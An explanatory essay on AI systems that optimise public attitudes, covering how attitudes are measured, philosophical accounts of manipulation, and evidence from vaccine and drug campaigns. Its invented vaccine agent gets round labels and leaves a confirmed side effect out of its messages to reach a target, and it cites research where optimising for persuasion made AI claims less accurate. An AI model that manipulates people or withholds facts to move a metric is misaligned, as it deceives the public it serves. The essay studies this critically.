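# Optimising Public Attitudes with AI: Legitimate Influence and Manipulation

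## What does it mean to optimise a population's measured attitude?

Optimising a public attitude means choosing actions by their effect on a measure of what a population thinks, such as the share of adults who call a vaccine safe or how warmly party supporters feel towards the other side. Health agencies, political campaigns and advertisers have done this for decades, with staff writing the messages and pollsters measuring attitudes. AI systems can now do much of this work. They can write thousands of messages, hold a separate conversation with each recipient, measure the results and revise. Some influence of this kind seems plainly acceptable, since correcting dangerous false beliefs is part of a health agency's job. Some of it is manipulation, and telling the two apart requires understanding what is being measured and how a system changes it.

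### Attitudes and the instruments that record them

In psychology, an attitude is a person's overall evaluation of something, such as a vaccine, a political party or a brand. It can include beliefs ("this vaccine is safe"), feelings ("needles frighten me") and inclinations to act ("I will book an appointment"). Researchers cannot observe these directly, so they ask people about them. The recorded answer is the measured attitude, and it depends a good deal on how the researchers ask.

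The simplest way to measure an attitude is to ask a question with a handful of set answers. For the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *ASAPH W26 Vaccine Perceived Safety Items* (2026), 1,637 US adults rated several vaccines in late 2025, from "very safe" to "very unsafe", or chose "not sure". For the COVID-19 vaccine, 38% chose "very safe" and 27% "somewhat safe", which gives the headline figure of 65%. Reporting only the 38% would make the same answers look less favourable. Agreement items, which ask people how far they agree with a statement, work similarly, as do approval ratings. Interviewers for the American National Election Studies (ANES) ask whether people approve or disapprove of the way the president is handling the job, and then whether they do so strongly.

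To measure feelings on a finer scale, ANES has since 1970 used a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate a politician or group from 0 to 100 degrees, with 50 meaning neither warm nor cold. Political scientists measure affective polarisation by subtracting the rating people give the opposing party from the rating they give their own. In *Testing the Robustness of the ANES Feeling Thermometer Indicators of Affective Polarization*, Tyler and Iyengar (2023) reported that this gap rose from 24 degrees in 1980 to 51 in 2020. They also found that the move from face-to-face interviews to online forms had moderately inflated the series, although the growth in dislike was real. A score can therefore change when the underlying attitude hasn't, which matters more once an AI system is rewarded based on the score.

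Advertisers have their own version, the "brand lift" survey. The large platforms compare two groups of people rather than polling before and after a campaign. According to Google's *About Brand Lift*, YouTube shows a short survey both to people who saw an advertisement and to eligible people who did not, and the lift is the difference between their answers. Advertisers can choose up to three measures, including favourability and purchase intent, according to Google's *Set up Brand Lift*. Google bars surveys that collect viewers' feedback on health or political affiliation, but Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has run brand lift surveys on vaccines.

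A comparison group can reveal an effect that a before-and-after survey misses. The share of Americans calling childhood vaccines "very safe" fell from 63% in 2025 to 57% in 2026, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation's *One Year In* (2026). If a campaign had held its audience at 63% through that year, a before-and-after survey would have shown no effect, even though the campaign had prevented a six-point fall.

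### How large is a shift?

Researchers report most shifts in percentage points. A rise from 62% to 75% is 13 percentage points. The same change is a relative increase of 21%, which sounds more impressive. Real campaigns rarely produce shifts that large. *Digital Health Communication and Vaccine Confidence in Mexico* (Muñoz Cordero, Romero Feregrino and colleagues, 2026) analysed five COVID-19 vaccine campaigns that a Mexican vaccinology association ran on Facebook and Instagram in 2021 and 2022. Meta's surveys asked people how safe they thought a vaccine was "for people like you". The share giving a positive answer changed by between −1.1 and +2.4 percentage points across the campaigns.

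Conversations with AI systems appear to do far better. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), UK adults discussed a political issue with a language model that was trying to persuade them. Four leading models of spring 2025 shifted agreement by roughly 9 to 12 "percentage points" relative to a control group. These are points on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged over people, not shares of the population. An average shift of ten could mean that everyone moved ten points or that a tenth of the participants crossed the entire scale. How many ended up on the "agree" side depends on how many started just short of it. In a follow-up to one of the experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month.

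To compare studies that use different scales, researchers divide the shift by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread around their average. Jia, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, moved posts promoting anti-democratic attitudes further down a social media feed and found that hostility towards the opposing party fell by 0.25 standard deviations. If thermometer ratings had a standard deviation of 20 degrees, that would be 5 degrees. For a yes-or-no question, the standard deviation is the square root of p(1 − p), where p is the share who say yes. At 62% this is about 0.49, so a rise of 13 points is about 0.27 standard deviations, and the best of the Mexican results is about 0.05.

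### The optimising loop

To optimise a population's measured attitude, someone chooses an action, such as sending a message, and measures the attitude among people who received it and among a comparison group who did not. They keep the messages with the largest difference, write variations on them, and repeat the process, without needing a theory of why a message works.

Hackenburg and colleagues built an automated version. They trained a "reward model", a second AI system that predicts belief change from the text of a conversation, on 56,283 persuasive conversations in which they knew how far each participant's opinion had moved. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 possible replies, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added an average of 2.3 points of persuasion on two openly available models, but only about 0.6 on the leading commercial models.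 Across the study, the methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Accuracy affected a reply's score from the reward model only so far as it helped to persuade.

The choice of metric matters as much as the loop. One of the Mexican campaigns reached 1.9 million accounts of younger women in four cities and raised perceived safety by 2.4 points, for $14,920. Another reached 21.6 million accounts nationwide and raised it by 1.5 points, for $68,493. Multiplying reach by lift suggests that the first moved about 46,000 people at about 33 cents each, and the second 324,000 at about 21 cents each. The estimate for the second campaign is shaky because Meta does not count a lift below two points as significant. A system told to maximise lift would copy the first campaign, while one told to minimise the cost per person moved would copy the second.

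### Objective, means or side effect

An attitude can play three roles in such a loop. One is the stated objective, as in the experiment by Jia and colleagues. They turned an established survey measure of anti-democratic attitudes into instructions for GPT-4 to score political posts, then ranked the feed by those scores. The ranking used only the scores of the posts, and the researchers checked afterwards whether readers' feelings had changed. Changing those feelings was the declared purpose, so anyone who objected would have known what to object to.

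More often the attitude is a means to a behaviour. According to its plans, the Mexican association wanted people to get vaccinated and meant to achieve this by raising confidence in vaccines. Its surveys covered only beliefs, so nobody knows how many vaccinations followed. The test of whether an attitude is a means or the objective is what would count as success if the attitude or the behaviour changed without the other. Suppose a vaccination van outside the factory gate filled every appointment but changed nobody's opinion. An organisation that wants belief only for the sake of vaccination would have what it wanted, but a system whose objective is the belief itself would have achieved nothing. That system would get the highest possible score if everyone called the vaccine safe, even if nobody got vaccinated.

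An AI system can also change attitudes as a side effect of pursuing another objective. Social media companies commonly rank posts by predicted engagement, meaning clicks, likes and viewing time. Jia and colleagues argue that such ranking can feed partisan hostility, although they acknowledge that researchers disagree about the mechanism. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which AI products built for engagement, such as some companion apps, fostered psychological dependence or reinforced harmful beliefs. Developers of such systems can truthfully say that they did not set out to change anyone's beliefs, so a rule against deliberately changing attitudes would not cover these shifts.

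### Kinds of influence

Persuasion, in the broad sense, is changing someone's mind through communication. Rational persuasion gives people accurate reasons and evidence that they can weigh and reject, as when a doctor goes through the trial results and answers questions. Manipulation impairs or bypasses a person's ability to respond to reasons, for instance by stoking a parent's panic until the parent stops thinking. Accounts of manipulation differ on the details, and Bengio and colleagues emphasise the person's lack of full awareness or understanding.

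Deception is deliberately causing someone to believe something false. Coercion uses force or threats to leave a person no acceptable alternative, as when an employer threatens to dismiss anyone who refuses an injection. It changes behaviour far more readily than belief. A nudge changes how a choice is presented in order to steer people, without removing options or changing incentives much, as when a clinic books an appointment by default and lets the patient cancel it. The categories overlap. A lie about side effects is deception and, on most accounts, also manipulation.

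### An invented case: from 62% to 75%

Suppose 62% of adults agree that a certain vaccine is safe, and a health agency instructs an AI agent, a system that can plan and carry out tasks on its own, to raise that share to 75% in six months. The agent can write messages, buy advertising, run a chatbot and commission surveys.

The starting point is realistic, since it is close to the 65% that the Annenberg Public Policy Center recorded for the COVID-19 vaccine. The target is steep, because the same question produced 73% in August 2022, and the agent has six months to achieve a rise larger than that 8-point fall, which took over three years. Judging whether the agent had succeeded would also take care, as Annenberg's margin of error was ±3.5 points and the change between two separate surveys of that size has a margin of about 5. A more serious worry is that if honest messages can't reach the target,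 the agent will be under pressure to use dishonest ones.

The instruction does not specify which messages the agent may use. A summary of the trial data, a moving story about a sick child and an exaggerated account of the disease would all be candidates, and the loop ranks them only by lift.

Nor does it settle who should receive them. Gaining thirteen points means persuading about one in three of the 38% who do not yet agree. If the agent's population is similar to Annenberg's respondents, only 10% of whom answered "not sure" about the COVID-19 vaccine, it could convince every undecided person and still fall short. The undecided seem the natural audience, since KFF (2026), an American health policy research organisation, found that more adults are uncertain about common vaccine myths than definitely believe them, but the agent would also have to persuade people who now think the vaccine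 unsafe. That would involve it in party politics in the United States, where KFF found in January 2026 that 79% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were confident in the COVID-19 vaccine's safety. The agent might focus on whoever is easiest to persuade, and a national figure of 75% would not show whom it had left alone.

The agency could disclose that an AI system wrote the message, that it was written to meet a numerical target, or that software chose the wording because it was likely to change people's minds. It could disclose only the first. Bengio and colleagues report that labelling content as AI-generated has not proved effective at reducing manipulation, so the easiest disclosure may also be the least protective. If the AI agent can decide whether to label its messages, it will treat the label as one more feature to test, and drop it if the measured attitude rises without it.

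Finally, the evidence may change. Suppose in the fourth month regulators confirm a rare heart complication in young men. An honest agency would want young men to know about it, even if fewer of them went on to call the vaccine safe. But until someone rewrites the instruction, the target is still 75%, so the agent does better by leaving the finding out of its messages. Every young man who reads the news and sensibly revises his opinion counts against the target.

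## What makes an influence manipulative?

Most people can recognise manipulation, but philosophers have struggled to define it. They generally agree that it is neither rational persuasion nor coercion, but many kinds of influence fall between the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) opens with a man who wants to change a woman's plans and has run out of arguments. He might exaggerate, nag her, make her feel guilty, make her doubt her own judgement or threaten to sulk. Some of these tactics give her a false picture of her situation, while others wear her down. A definition has to cover both kinds without counting a friendly smile as manipulation.

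Robert Noggle, who wrote that entry and revised it in March 2026, separates the question of which influences are manipulative from whether, and why, they are wrong. The invented health agency might have to admit that a message from its vaccine agent is manipulative, but it could still argue that sending the message was justified.

### Bypassing reason

The most popular idea is that a manipulator gets around the target's reasoning. People commonly imagine that subliminal advertising works this way, with a message too brief to notice making someone want a drink. Real subliminal advertising is probably much weaker, but if it did work like that, few people would hesitate to call it manipulation.

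Taken literally, though, the definition covers very little else. Someone who gives in to a guilt trip, for example, has usually thought about it, often at length. But if "bypassing reason" means any influence other than argument, the definition covers far too much. Cohen (2025) points out in *An Elusive Concept* that people smile at clerks to get better service and dress up for job interviews, and normally nobody thinks worse of them for it. Even tone of voice influences people without argument. "Go on, do as you said!" can be an order or a plea, depending on how the speaker says it.

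Many philosophers therefore add that a manipulator may corrupt a person's reasoning instead of bypassing it. Cohen answers with a case from the philosopher Moti Gorin. Jacques believes that life would not be worth living without God. His cousin James, who will inherit his money, presents him with the best arguments for atheism in the hope that Jacques will kill himself, and he does. Jacques reasoned well throughout, yet James surely manipulated him, so manipulation can work through good reasoning.

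### Hidden influence

Perhaps influence is manipulative when its target doesn't notice it. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argued in 2019 that manipulation is hidden influence, meaning influence that people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This definition fits framing effects. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when they hear that 90% of patients survive it than when they hear that 10% die, and a patient may not realise that the wording made a difference. The definition also separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion, which both tend to happen in the open.

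*(Online) manipulation* (Klenk, 2021) describes cases of manipulation that is not hidden. In one, taken from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, Janice has booked a trip to New York. Her father thinks the city is dangerous and spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, until she feels so guilty that she cancels. In another, a marketing expert who had not planned to have children sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She begins to doubt her decision, even though she knows exactly how the targeting works and who profits from it.

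Klenk also objects that, by this definition, a salesman has not manipulated a car buyer who spots his trick, even though he did exactly what he would have done to a more gullible customer. It would be odd if the nature of his act depended on the buyer's alertness. The definition also makes it tempting to respond to manipulation by teaching the public to notice it, and to leave the manipulators alone. Its defenders could say that an attempt to hide the influence is enough for manipulation, but Susser and his co-authors explicitly require success.

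In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), Carroll, Chan and colleagues nevertheless think that covertness is probably necessary. They argue that influence a person notices is persuasion if the person accepts it and coercion if not. But Janice could still have gone to New York, so coercion seems the wrong word for what her father did. If manipulation has to be hidden, the health agency can avoid it by telling people exactly what its agent is doing. But if Klenk is right, a fully informed parent can still be manipulated, and a publicity test, which asks whether an influencer could disclose the aim and the method, would miss some manipulation.

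### Trickery, and the case of emotional appeals

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) started from the idea that beliefs, desires and emotions are subject to standards. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters for the choice. A manipulator tries to make someone's state of mind fall short of these standards. Lying is the special case in which the faulty state is a belief. Claudia Mills similarly described manipulators as people who offer bad reasons disguised as good ones. Barnhill added that falling short of the standards is typically not in the target's interest. Shakespeare's Iago fits all three descriptions. He gives Othello false beliefs, along with suspicion and jealousy that the facts do not warrant.

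This approach deals much better with emotional appeals. A photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet may tell a smoker nothing new, so it is not an argument in the ordinary sense. But a smoker can know the statistics and still feel no concern. If the photograph makes her fear more proportionate to the danger, she can decide better. Noggle's test, as Cohen reports it, is whether the influencer is trying to improve or degrade the target's decision-making. A genuine photograph of a very rare condition would still degrade it if presented as what smokers can expect.

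The same goes for the moving story about a sick child that the vaccine agent might send. If the story is true and the child's illness is a fairly common result of infection, it helps parents understand what the figures mean. If only one infected child in 100,000 becomes that ill and the message gives no hint of this, it makes parents more afraid than the risk warrants. To judge whether the message is manipulative, someone therefore has to compare the emotion it stirs with the facts, not just check whether it stirs emotion.

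Philosophers who favour the trickery view disagree about whose standards count. Noggle (1996) and Mills hold that manipulators try to induce mental states that they themselves regard as faulty. On this view, a campaigner who sincerely believes an exaggerated figure is not manipulating anyone by citing it. Jason Hanna argues that the state must actually be faulty, whatever the influencer thinks. The choice matters for software, which may not represent a parent's fear as excessive or reasonable at all.

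The trickery view struggles to explain why nagging and peer pressure are manipulative, since they need not leave anyone with a false belief or an inappropriate feeling. Cohen adds a subtler case, in which a beggar follows a family until they enter an expensive chocolate shop, then approaches the father in front of his children. The father gives in accordance with his own values, with no false belief or inappropriate feeling. Cohen still thinks the beggar manipulated him. Some readers will think the beggar merely chose his moment well, as any fundraiser would. Cohen's point is easier to accept about a psychotherapist who covertly encourages a patient to fall in love with him because it will help the treatment. The patient may end up with more accurate beliefs and healthier feelings, but the method still looks manipulative.

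### Pressure and mistakes

In their 1986 book on informed consent, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is the best course, and could refuse, but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. They place such cases between persuasion, which exerts no pressure, and coercion, which exerts so much that people can hardly resist.

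The pressure view covers nagging and sulking, which the trickery view leaves out. It fails as a complete definition because listing an option first can influence a choice without pressuring anyone. Cohen doubts that the scale of pressure works even where there is pressure. He imagines a gang member who threatens to beat someone up for a pair of shoes, and a bored millionaire who offers a million dollars for them. The offer may well be harder to resist than the threat, yet only the threat is coercion. But most of the philosophers who write about pressure claim only that it is one form of manipulation.

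The two remaining forms, trickery and pressure, have nothing obvious in common. In his 2025 book, Noggle argues that both work by getting someone to make a mistake, an idea he outlined in *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020). Trickery produces a faulty belief, feeling or pattern of attention. Pressure works when the target acts against her own better judgement, which philosophers call akrasia. Someone who gives in to nagging, for example, may know that ending it isn't worth what she has agreed to do.

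Cohen's counterexample to the earlier version of Noggle's account also seems to count against the later one. One parent wants to go camping and the other does not. The first calls out to the children, "Who wants to go on a camping trip?", and they cheer. The other parent correctly judges that going is now better than disappointing them. The first parent seems to have manipulated the second, but the second made no mistake in giving in. Noggle could reply that this is a different kind of manipulation, because the first parent changed the situation without tampering with anyone's mind. But the distinction is hard to apply, because changing a situation can be a way of tampering with someone's mind, as when Iago deceived Othello partly by planting a handkerchief.

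### Reasons, and not caring about them

Gorin's own theory is that a manipulator deliberately fails to track reasons, and he lists four ways of doing this. The influencer may think the target has no good reason to do what the influencer wants. He may think there is a good reason but not be moved by it, or be moved by it but lead the target to act on a different one. Or he may use a method, such as background music, that does not reliably track reasons. The theory covers the case of Jacques, because his cousin was interested only in the money. Massimo Renzo similarly argues that manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that those people do the wrong thing or do the right thing for the wrong reason. A parent who has a child vaccinated because of an exaggerated story may be doing the right thing for the wrong reason.

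Cohen objects that an encouraging pat on the shoulder doesn't track reasons either. He also shows that Gorin's list leaves out important context. If Dina asks David whether she should go to a party and he gives her a good reason to go, it hardly matters that he privately hopes she will bring a friend he likes. His motive matters a great deal, though, if he knows that Dina is interested in him and seeks her out to say the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry raises the further difficulty that philosophers recognise many kinds of reason. A parent may have a moral reason to vaccinate for other people's sake and a much weaker reason that concerns only her own child, and a message could track one and ignore the other.

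Klenk focuses on the influencer's attitude towards reasons rather than on the reasons themselves. He defines a manipulator as someone who aims to get a person to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregards whether that method shows the person any reasons there are to do so. Such reasons may exist, and the manipulator may even care that they do. Janice's father presumably believed that New York was dangerous, but he would have used guilt whether or not it showed her anything about the danger, and for Klenk this makes his behaviour manipulative.

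The optimising loop fits this definition almost exactly, since it would keep a winning message whether or not it gave anybody a reason. A clear summary of the trial data might win, but a misleading one could have won in the same way. Requiring every message to be accurate would only partly help, because a true message can work through something other than the reasons in it, as sincere flattery can.

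The drawback of Klenk's definition is that it makes a lot of behaviour manipulative. Parents constantly manipulate their small children, and officials manipulate people whenever they choose a method simply because it works. Smiling at a clerk probably counts too. Klenk accepts much of this because he does not think manipulation is wrong by definition, and he suspects it is often permissible. Anyone who adopts his definition therefore still has to work out when manipulation is wrong.

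### A concept without a sharp boundary

So many counterexamples may suggest that no definition will work. In *Manipulation*, Cohen (2025) argues that manipulation is a "cluster concept". People apply it when enough features from a list are present, much as doctors diagnose some syndromes, and no single feature is necessary. Cohen thinks that calling something manipulation involves seeing one person as operating another like a machine. The features on the list include getting into the target's head, exploiting psychological weaknesses, lacking transparency, having unwanted effects on the target and departing from what people would expect in the situation. An act can have more or fewer of these features, so there is no point at which manipulation begins.

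This explains why each definition works for some cases and fails on others. It is less helpful for judging a borderline message, because the list doesn't specify how many features are enough. In *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, Jongepier and Klenk summarise Barnhill's practical response to this problem. When people call an influence manipulative, she suggests, it is better to find out what worries them about it and whether that worry is justified than to argue about the word.

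The theoretical dispute continues. De Marco and Davies announced in *Journal of Practical Ethics new content alert* that the journal's September 2026 issue would carry an exchange between Noggle and Cohen, with comments by four other philosophers to follow in March 2027.

### Is manipulation always wrong?

Few philosophers think manipulation is wrong in every case. If an interrogator could find a hidden bomb only by manipulating the terrorist who planted it, hardly anyone would tell him to let it explode. A more common view is that manipulation is "pro tanto" wrong, meaning that it always counts against an action but other considerations can outweigh it. On this view, the interrogator may manipulate the terrorist, but he ought to use an honest method if one would work equally well.

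Another view is that manipulation is presumed wrong, but that in some settings the presumption fails altogether, leaving no wrong to outweigh. For example, a playwright who works on the audience's emotions needs no excuse, and neither does a footballer who feints. Marcia Baron combines the two views, holding that some manipulation is entirely innocent and the rest is wrong unless something outweighs it.

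If an epidemic only outweighs the wrong of manipulating the public, a health agency must still look for an honest message that would work as well. It has no such duty if the epidemic cancels the wrong completely. The first view is more plausible. However dangerous the disease, it still seems to matter if the agency manipulates people who would have listened to the evidence.

Cohen, in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, denies even that manipulation is bad in itself. He argues that none of the features that might make it wrong, such as deception, exploitation and disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case. He also points to the good it does as a "social lubricant", easing cooperation and understanding where argument would be useless or make things worse. The disagreement is partly about words, since Cohen counts many small acts of tact as manipulation, and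 anyone who does that will find manipulation less objectionable on average. His argument also draws much of its force from ordinary social life, where both sides know the customs and can answer back, and a state agency writing to millions of people is in a different situation.

Harm can make manipulation worse, but it is not the only thing that can make it wrong. Suppose an exaggerated story frightens a mother into having her child vaccinated, and the vaccine later protects the child from a serious illness. Most people think she would still have a complaint about being manipulated, even though she and her child are better off.

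Autonomy, roughly the ability to govern one's own life, seems to explain it better. The mother made an important decision based on a picture that someone had distorted to influence her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry tests this explanation with a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. A friend manipulates her into sticking to her decision. He has arguably protected her autonomy, but it would have been better to help her without manipulation. One answer is that he undermined her autonomy briefly and strengthened it in the long run, so what he did was partly wrong, but not wrong enough to condemn.

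Sarah Buss is sceptical of the whole approach. She argues that manipulators usually leave their targets to make their own choices, and that people who value their autonomy would not reject all manipulation, since courtship often involves some. Her opponents can reply that a choice based on false information is less autonomous even if the target still makes it. Renzo objects to well-meant manipulation on different grounds. He argues that the manipulator uses the target's own capacity to reason as a tool for an imposed end, even if that end is the target's happiness. This seems close to what the mother would resent, since the agency treated her judgement as something to steer towards a result.

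Sophie Gibert thinks all these explanations are mistaken, because manipulation is never wrong in itself. When a case of manipulation is wrong, she thinks, it is wrong because it violates some other right. Her critics question whether every wrongful case violates such a right. The mother's complaint is a good test, since it isn't obvious which right the agency violated if it never quite lied to her.

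### Can a system without human intentions manipulate?

The manipulators discussed so far have all been people. An optimising loop could easily select messages that would count as manipulative if a person had chosen them for their effect. But nobody chose them, and the software may have no intentions in the ordinary sense.

Even among people, the intention behind manipulation need not be very specific. Baron argues that it is enough to want someone to do something and to be reckless about how one gets them to do it. Kate Manne describes a woman who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. She makes them feel guilty without consciously meaning to, and Manne thinks she manipulates them anyway. One could insist that manipulation requires intention and conclude that the software merely does something similar, but that conclusion would suit companies that prefer not to know how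 their systems work.

Klenk's definition looks easier to extend to machines, but if applied too broadly it would also cover thunderstorms. A storm keeps people indoors with no concern for whether it gives them reasons to stay there, and nobody thinks that storms manipulate. In Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024), Klenk suggests asking whether the influence is accidental. YouTube's recommender system, the software that selects videos for each viewer, keeps people watching because its designers set it to maximise engagement. That function explains the system's influence, much as an intention would explain a person's. The vaccine agent also has such a function. In *The Ethics of Generative AI*, Klenk (2025) warns that benign aims do not rule out manipulation, since a system may pursue better health by means that bypass people's reasoning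 or consent.

We can also judge the people who built the software. If they took too little care to prevent manipulative methods, they are at fault even if they never wanted such methods. Carroll and colleagues likewise insist that designers remain responsible, although their paper is about systems that manipulate without anyone intending it. They examine four properties that a definition of manipulation might use (incentives, intent, covertness and harm) and ask how to measure them, but they do not settle on a definition.

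A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases the reward it receives in training. One way to find such incentives is to draw a diagram with arrows from the system's actions to the things they affect, and from those things to its reward. If a path from action to reward passes through a person's beliefs, the system has an incentive to change those beliefs. Such a path can be hard to identify in a recommender system, but it is obvious with the vaccine agent because the measured attitude is the objective. An incentive does not prove that manipulation occurred, because the system may have had too little data or training to discover what works.

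For this reason Carroll and colleagues also consider intent, by which they mean that the system's behaviour reflects some reasoning or planning about its objective, not that it has a mind. One proposal they discuss treats an action as intended if the system could have done something else and expected the action to serve its objective at least as well as any alternative. This is hard to check in a language model because its expectations are not written down anywhere. Another approach is to test whether the system would adapt if its actions had different effects. An auditor could give the vaccine agent a simulated audience that frightening stories do not affect. If the agent stopped sending the stories, that would suggest it had been using fear because it was effective.

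Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. They may not know how it makes decisions, how its developers trained it or even that it is operating, and it is unclear which kind of ignorance makes an influence covert. Surveys are unreliable here because asking people whether a system changed their behaviour can prompt them to say yes.

Judging whether an influence harms people requires a baseline. Their earlier selves can't serve as one, because people change anyway, often for the better, for example by reading the news. Some researchers instead estimate how people would have changed without the system. But the absence of a recommender system could mean a chronological feed, a rival's product or no social media at all, and people's opinions might have become more polarised without it. The same difficulty would arise with the vaccine agent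 if confidence were already falling. Someone would have to decide whether halting the fall harmed or helped people, which statistics alone cannot settle.

A stricter approach would count all intentional influence as manipulation and so avoid the question of harm. Carroll and colleagues' counterexample is software that selects mathematics exercises to help students learn. The software has an incentive to change what students believe, and it would be useless if it didn't act on that incentive.

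### Where an investigator would have to look

Suppose an investigator is examining the story about the sick child, which the agent has sent to a million parents. If she accepts the trickery view, she can start with the message, checking whether the story is true, how often the illness takes that form, and whether the wording hides that frequency. To find pressure, she would look for appeals to guilt, threats of disapproval or constant repetition, so she would need to read everything a parent received, not just one message.

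To decide whether the story bypassed parents' reason or influenced them covertly, she would need to know how it worked. She could test whether it still worked on parents who also saw how common the illness was, and whether parents understood how the agent had selected the story for them. Renzo's view also requires evidence of how the story worked, as well as evidence that someone intended the interference.

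To apply Gorin's or Klenk's account, she would have to examine the influencer's state of mind or, with an AI agent, whatever plays that role. The relevant evidence is the agent's instruction, its reward and the record of rejected drafts. If the agent dropped a clearer version because it moved fewer people, that would be strong evidence of carelessness in Klenk's sense, even if every word of the final story were true.

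Under Noggle's 2025 account, she would examine the result by asking what parents now believe about the risk, whether their fear is in proportion to it, and whether they acted against their own better judgement. A rise from 62% to 75% doesn't measure any of these. Under Cohen's account, she would consider all of this evidence together and accept that she may not reach a clear verdict. In practice, the agency might give her only the messages and the final percentage. She could then check the story for falsehood and distortion, but she could not tell why the agent chose it.

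## When may a public health campaign set out to change beliefs?

Health agencies have a better claim than almost anyone else to change what the public thinks. A government that tells parents measles can kill and vaccination prevents it is trying to change an attitude that surveys measure, and few people would call that manipulation. Explaining why it is acceptable is harder, because other campaigns with equally good aims have hidden who was behind them, frightened people too much or possibly done harm.

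### The case for trying

An agency first needs good evidence for what it says. Regulators who have studied the trial data and the reports of side effects know more than most parents about how often a vaccine causes harm, so parents gain by listening to them. A public mandate also helps, because legislatures set up health agencies partly to inform people and can question officials or cut their funding if they do it badly. The case for a campaign is also stronger when a disease is infectious, since someone who refuses a vaccine because they wrongly think it is dangerous puts others at risk, including newborns too young to have it.

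These arguments work best for beliefs that people can check against facts, but many campaigns also try to change other kinds. *Digital public health interventions at scale* (Athey, Grabarz et al., 2023), a study of vaccine advertising on Facebook and Instagram, lists seven survey questions that advertisers used to measure success. Where to get vaccinated is a matter of fact. So, roughly, is how safe a vaccine is "for people like you", though the answer may depend on age and health. Other questions asked how important people felt vaccination was, and whether people whose opinions they valued would approve of it. One asked whether the advertiser was a trustworthy source. An organisation that optimises the answers to that question is trying to improve its own reputation, and a higher score benefits the public only if the organisation deserves it.

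A campaign can also aim for accurate beliefs instead of favourable answers. Wertz, Babińska and colleagues (2026), in *Ad-based social media interventions increase belief accuracy and generate pro-social opinions*, ran 48 field quasi-experiments in which Instagram advertisements showed verified facts to people who do not follow the news. COVID-19 vaccines were among the topics. The researchers also wanted to change some attitudes and intentions. Accuracy is still a safer target than approval, because a campaign judged on accuracy benefits from reporting a newly confirmed side effect, while the invented vaccine agent would benefit from leaving it out.

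### What vaccine advertising achieved

Athey and colleagues pooled 819 randomised experiments from 376 advertising campaigns, which 174 public health organisations ran between December 2020 and November 2021. The campaigns cost $39.4 million and reached 2.1 billion people. The experiments were brand lift surveys, in which Meta's software chose at random who would get the advertisement.

On average, the share of favourable answers rose by 0.55 percentage points, from a baseline of 55.7%. The paper's abstract reports this as close to 1%, which is the relative increase. Multiplied by the campaigns' reach, the 0.55-point rise comes to about 11.6 million people, at $3.41 each. The largest gain, 1.23 points, was in knowing where to get vaccinated. Belief in the vaccine's safety rose by 0.62 points. Athey and colleagues found no significant average effect on willingness to get vaccinated, belief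 in the vaccine's effectiveness or trust in the advertiser. The advertisements seem to have been better at informing people than at persuading them, and informing people is also the easiest part to defend.

Several of the researchers had financial ties to Meta, which sells the advertising, and one was a Meta employee. But they included nearly every relevant experiment on the platform, so they could not have picked out only the successes.

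Their estimate of $5.68 per additional vaccination is much less certain, because they had no data on whether the people in the experiments got vaccinated. They found that US counties with more favourable survey answers also had higher vaccination rates, by about 0.6 vaccinations for each favourable answer, and divided $3.41 by 0.6. This assumes that people whose answers change because of an advertisement behave like people who already held that view, and the researchers acknowledge that they could not test it.

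When researchers measure vaccination directly, the results can be disappointing. *Persuasive COVID-19 vaccination campaigns on Facebook and nationwide vaccination coverage* reports on UNICEF campaigns that reached more than 110 million Facebook users in Ukraine, India and Pakistan. In Ukraine, the researchers randomly assigned provinces to five or ten weeks of messages and found no effect on vaccination coverage. Videos in which doctors and nurses asked Americans to stay at home for the 2020 holidays did a little better. *Effects of a large-scale social media advertising campaign on holiday travel* found that the average distance people travelled before the holidays fell by about one percentage point where more users received the videos, but just as many people left home on the day itself.

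The vaccine agent's target of 13 points is about 24 times the average effect of the real campaigns, though an agent that can hold conversations might do better than an advertisement.

The experiments also show that an optimising loop can go badly wrong even when nobody is dishonest. A typical experiment, with about 1,860 survey responses, could reliably detect only effects of around six points or more, which is more than ten times the true average. At the usual 5% significance threshold, 70 of the 819 experiments found an effect, and chance alone would produce about 41. A system that kept every "winning" message would therefore keep many that won by chance. The results would also give no good reason to prefer a frightening message that won to an honest one that narrowly lost.

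### A good cause and a campaign that failed

The White House Office of National Drug Control Policy (ONDCP) ran the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign. Congress gave the campaign $1.225 billion between 1998 and 2004, and more than $1.4 billion by 2006, according to *ONDCP Media Campaign* (2006), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The campaign had a clear mandate, a popular aim and a plan drawn up with the help of more than 200 experts. Officials expected it to improve attitudes within two years and reduce drug use within three.

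For *Effects of the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign on youths*, Hornik, Jacobsohn and colleagues (2008) interviewed a nationally representative sample of young people up to four times between 1999 and 2004, starting with 8,117 of them. Most analyses showed no effect, and the effects they did find were the opposite of what the campaign intended. Young people who had seen more of the advertisements at one stage were later less determined to avoid marijuana and had weaker anti-drug norms. Those with greater exposure in the third round of interviews were also more likely to have started using marijuana by the fourth, though that result only just reached statistical significance.

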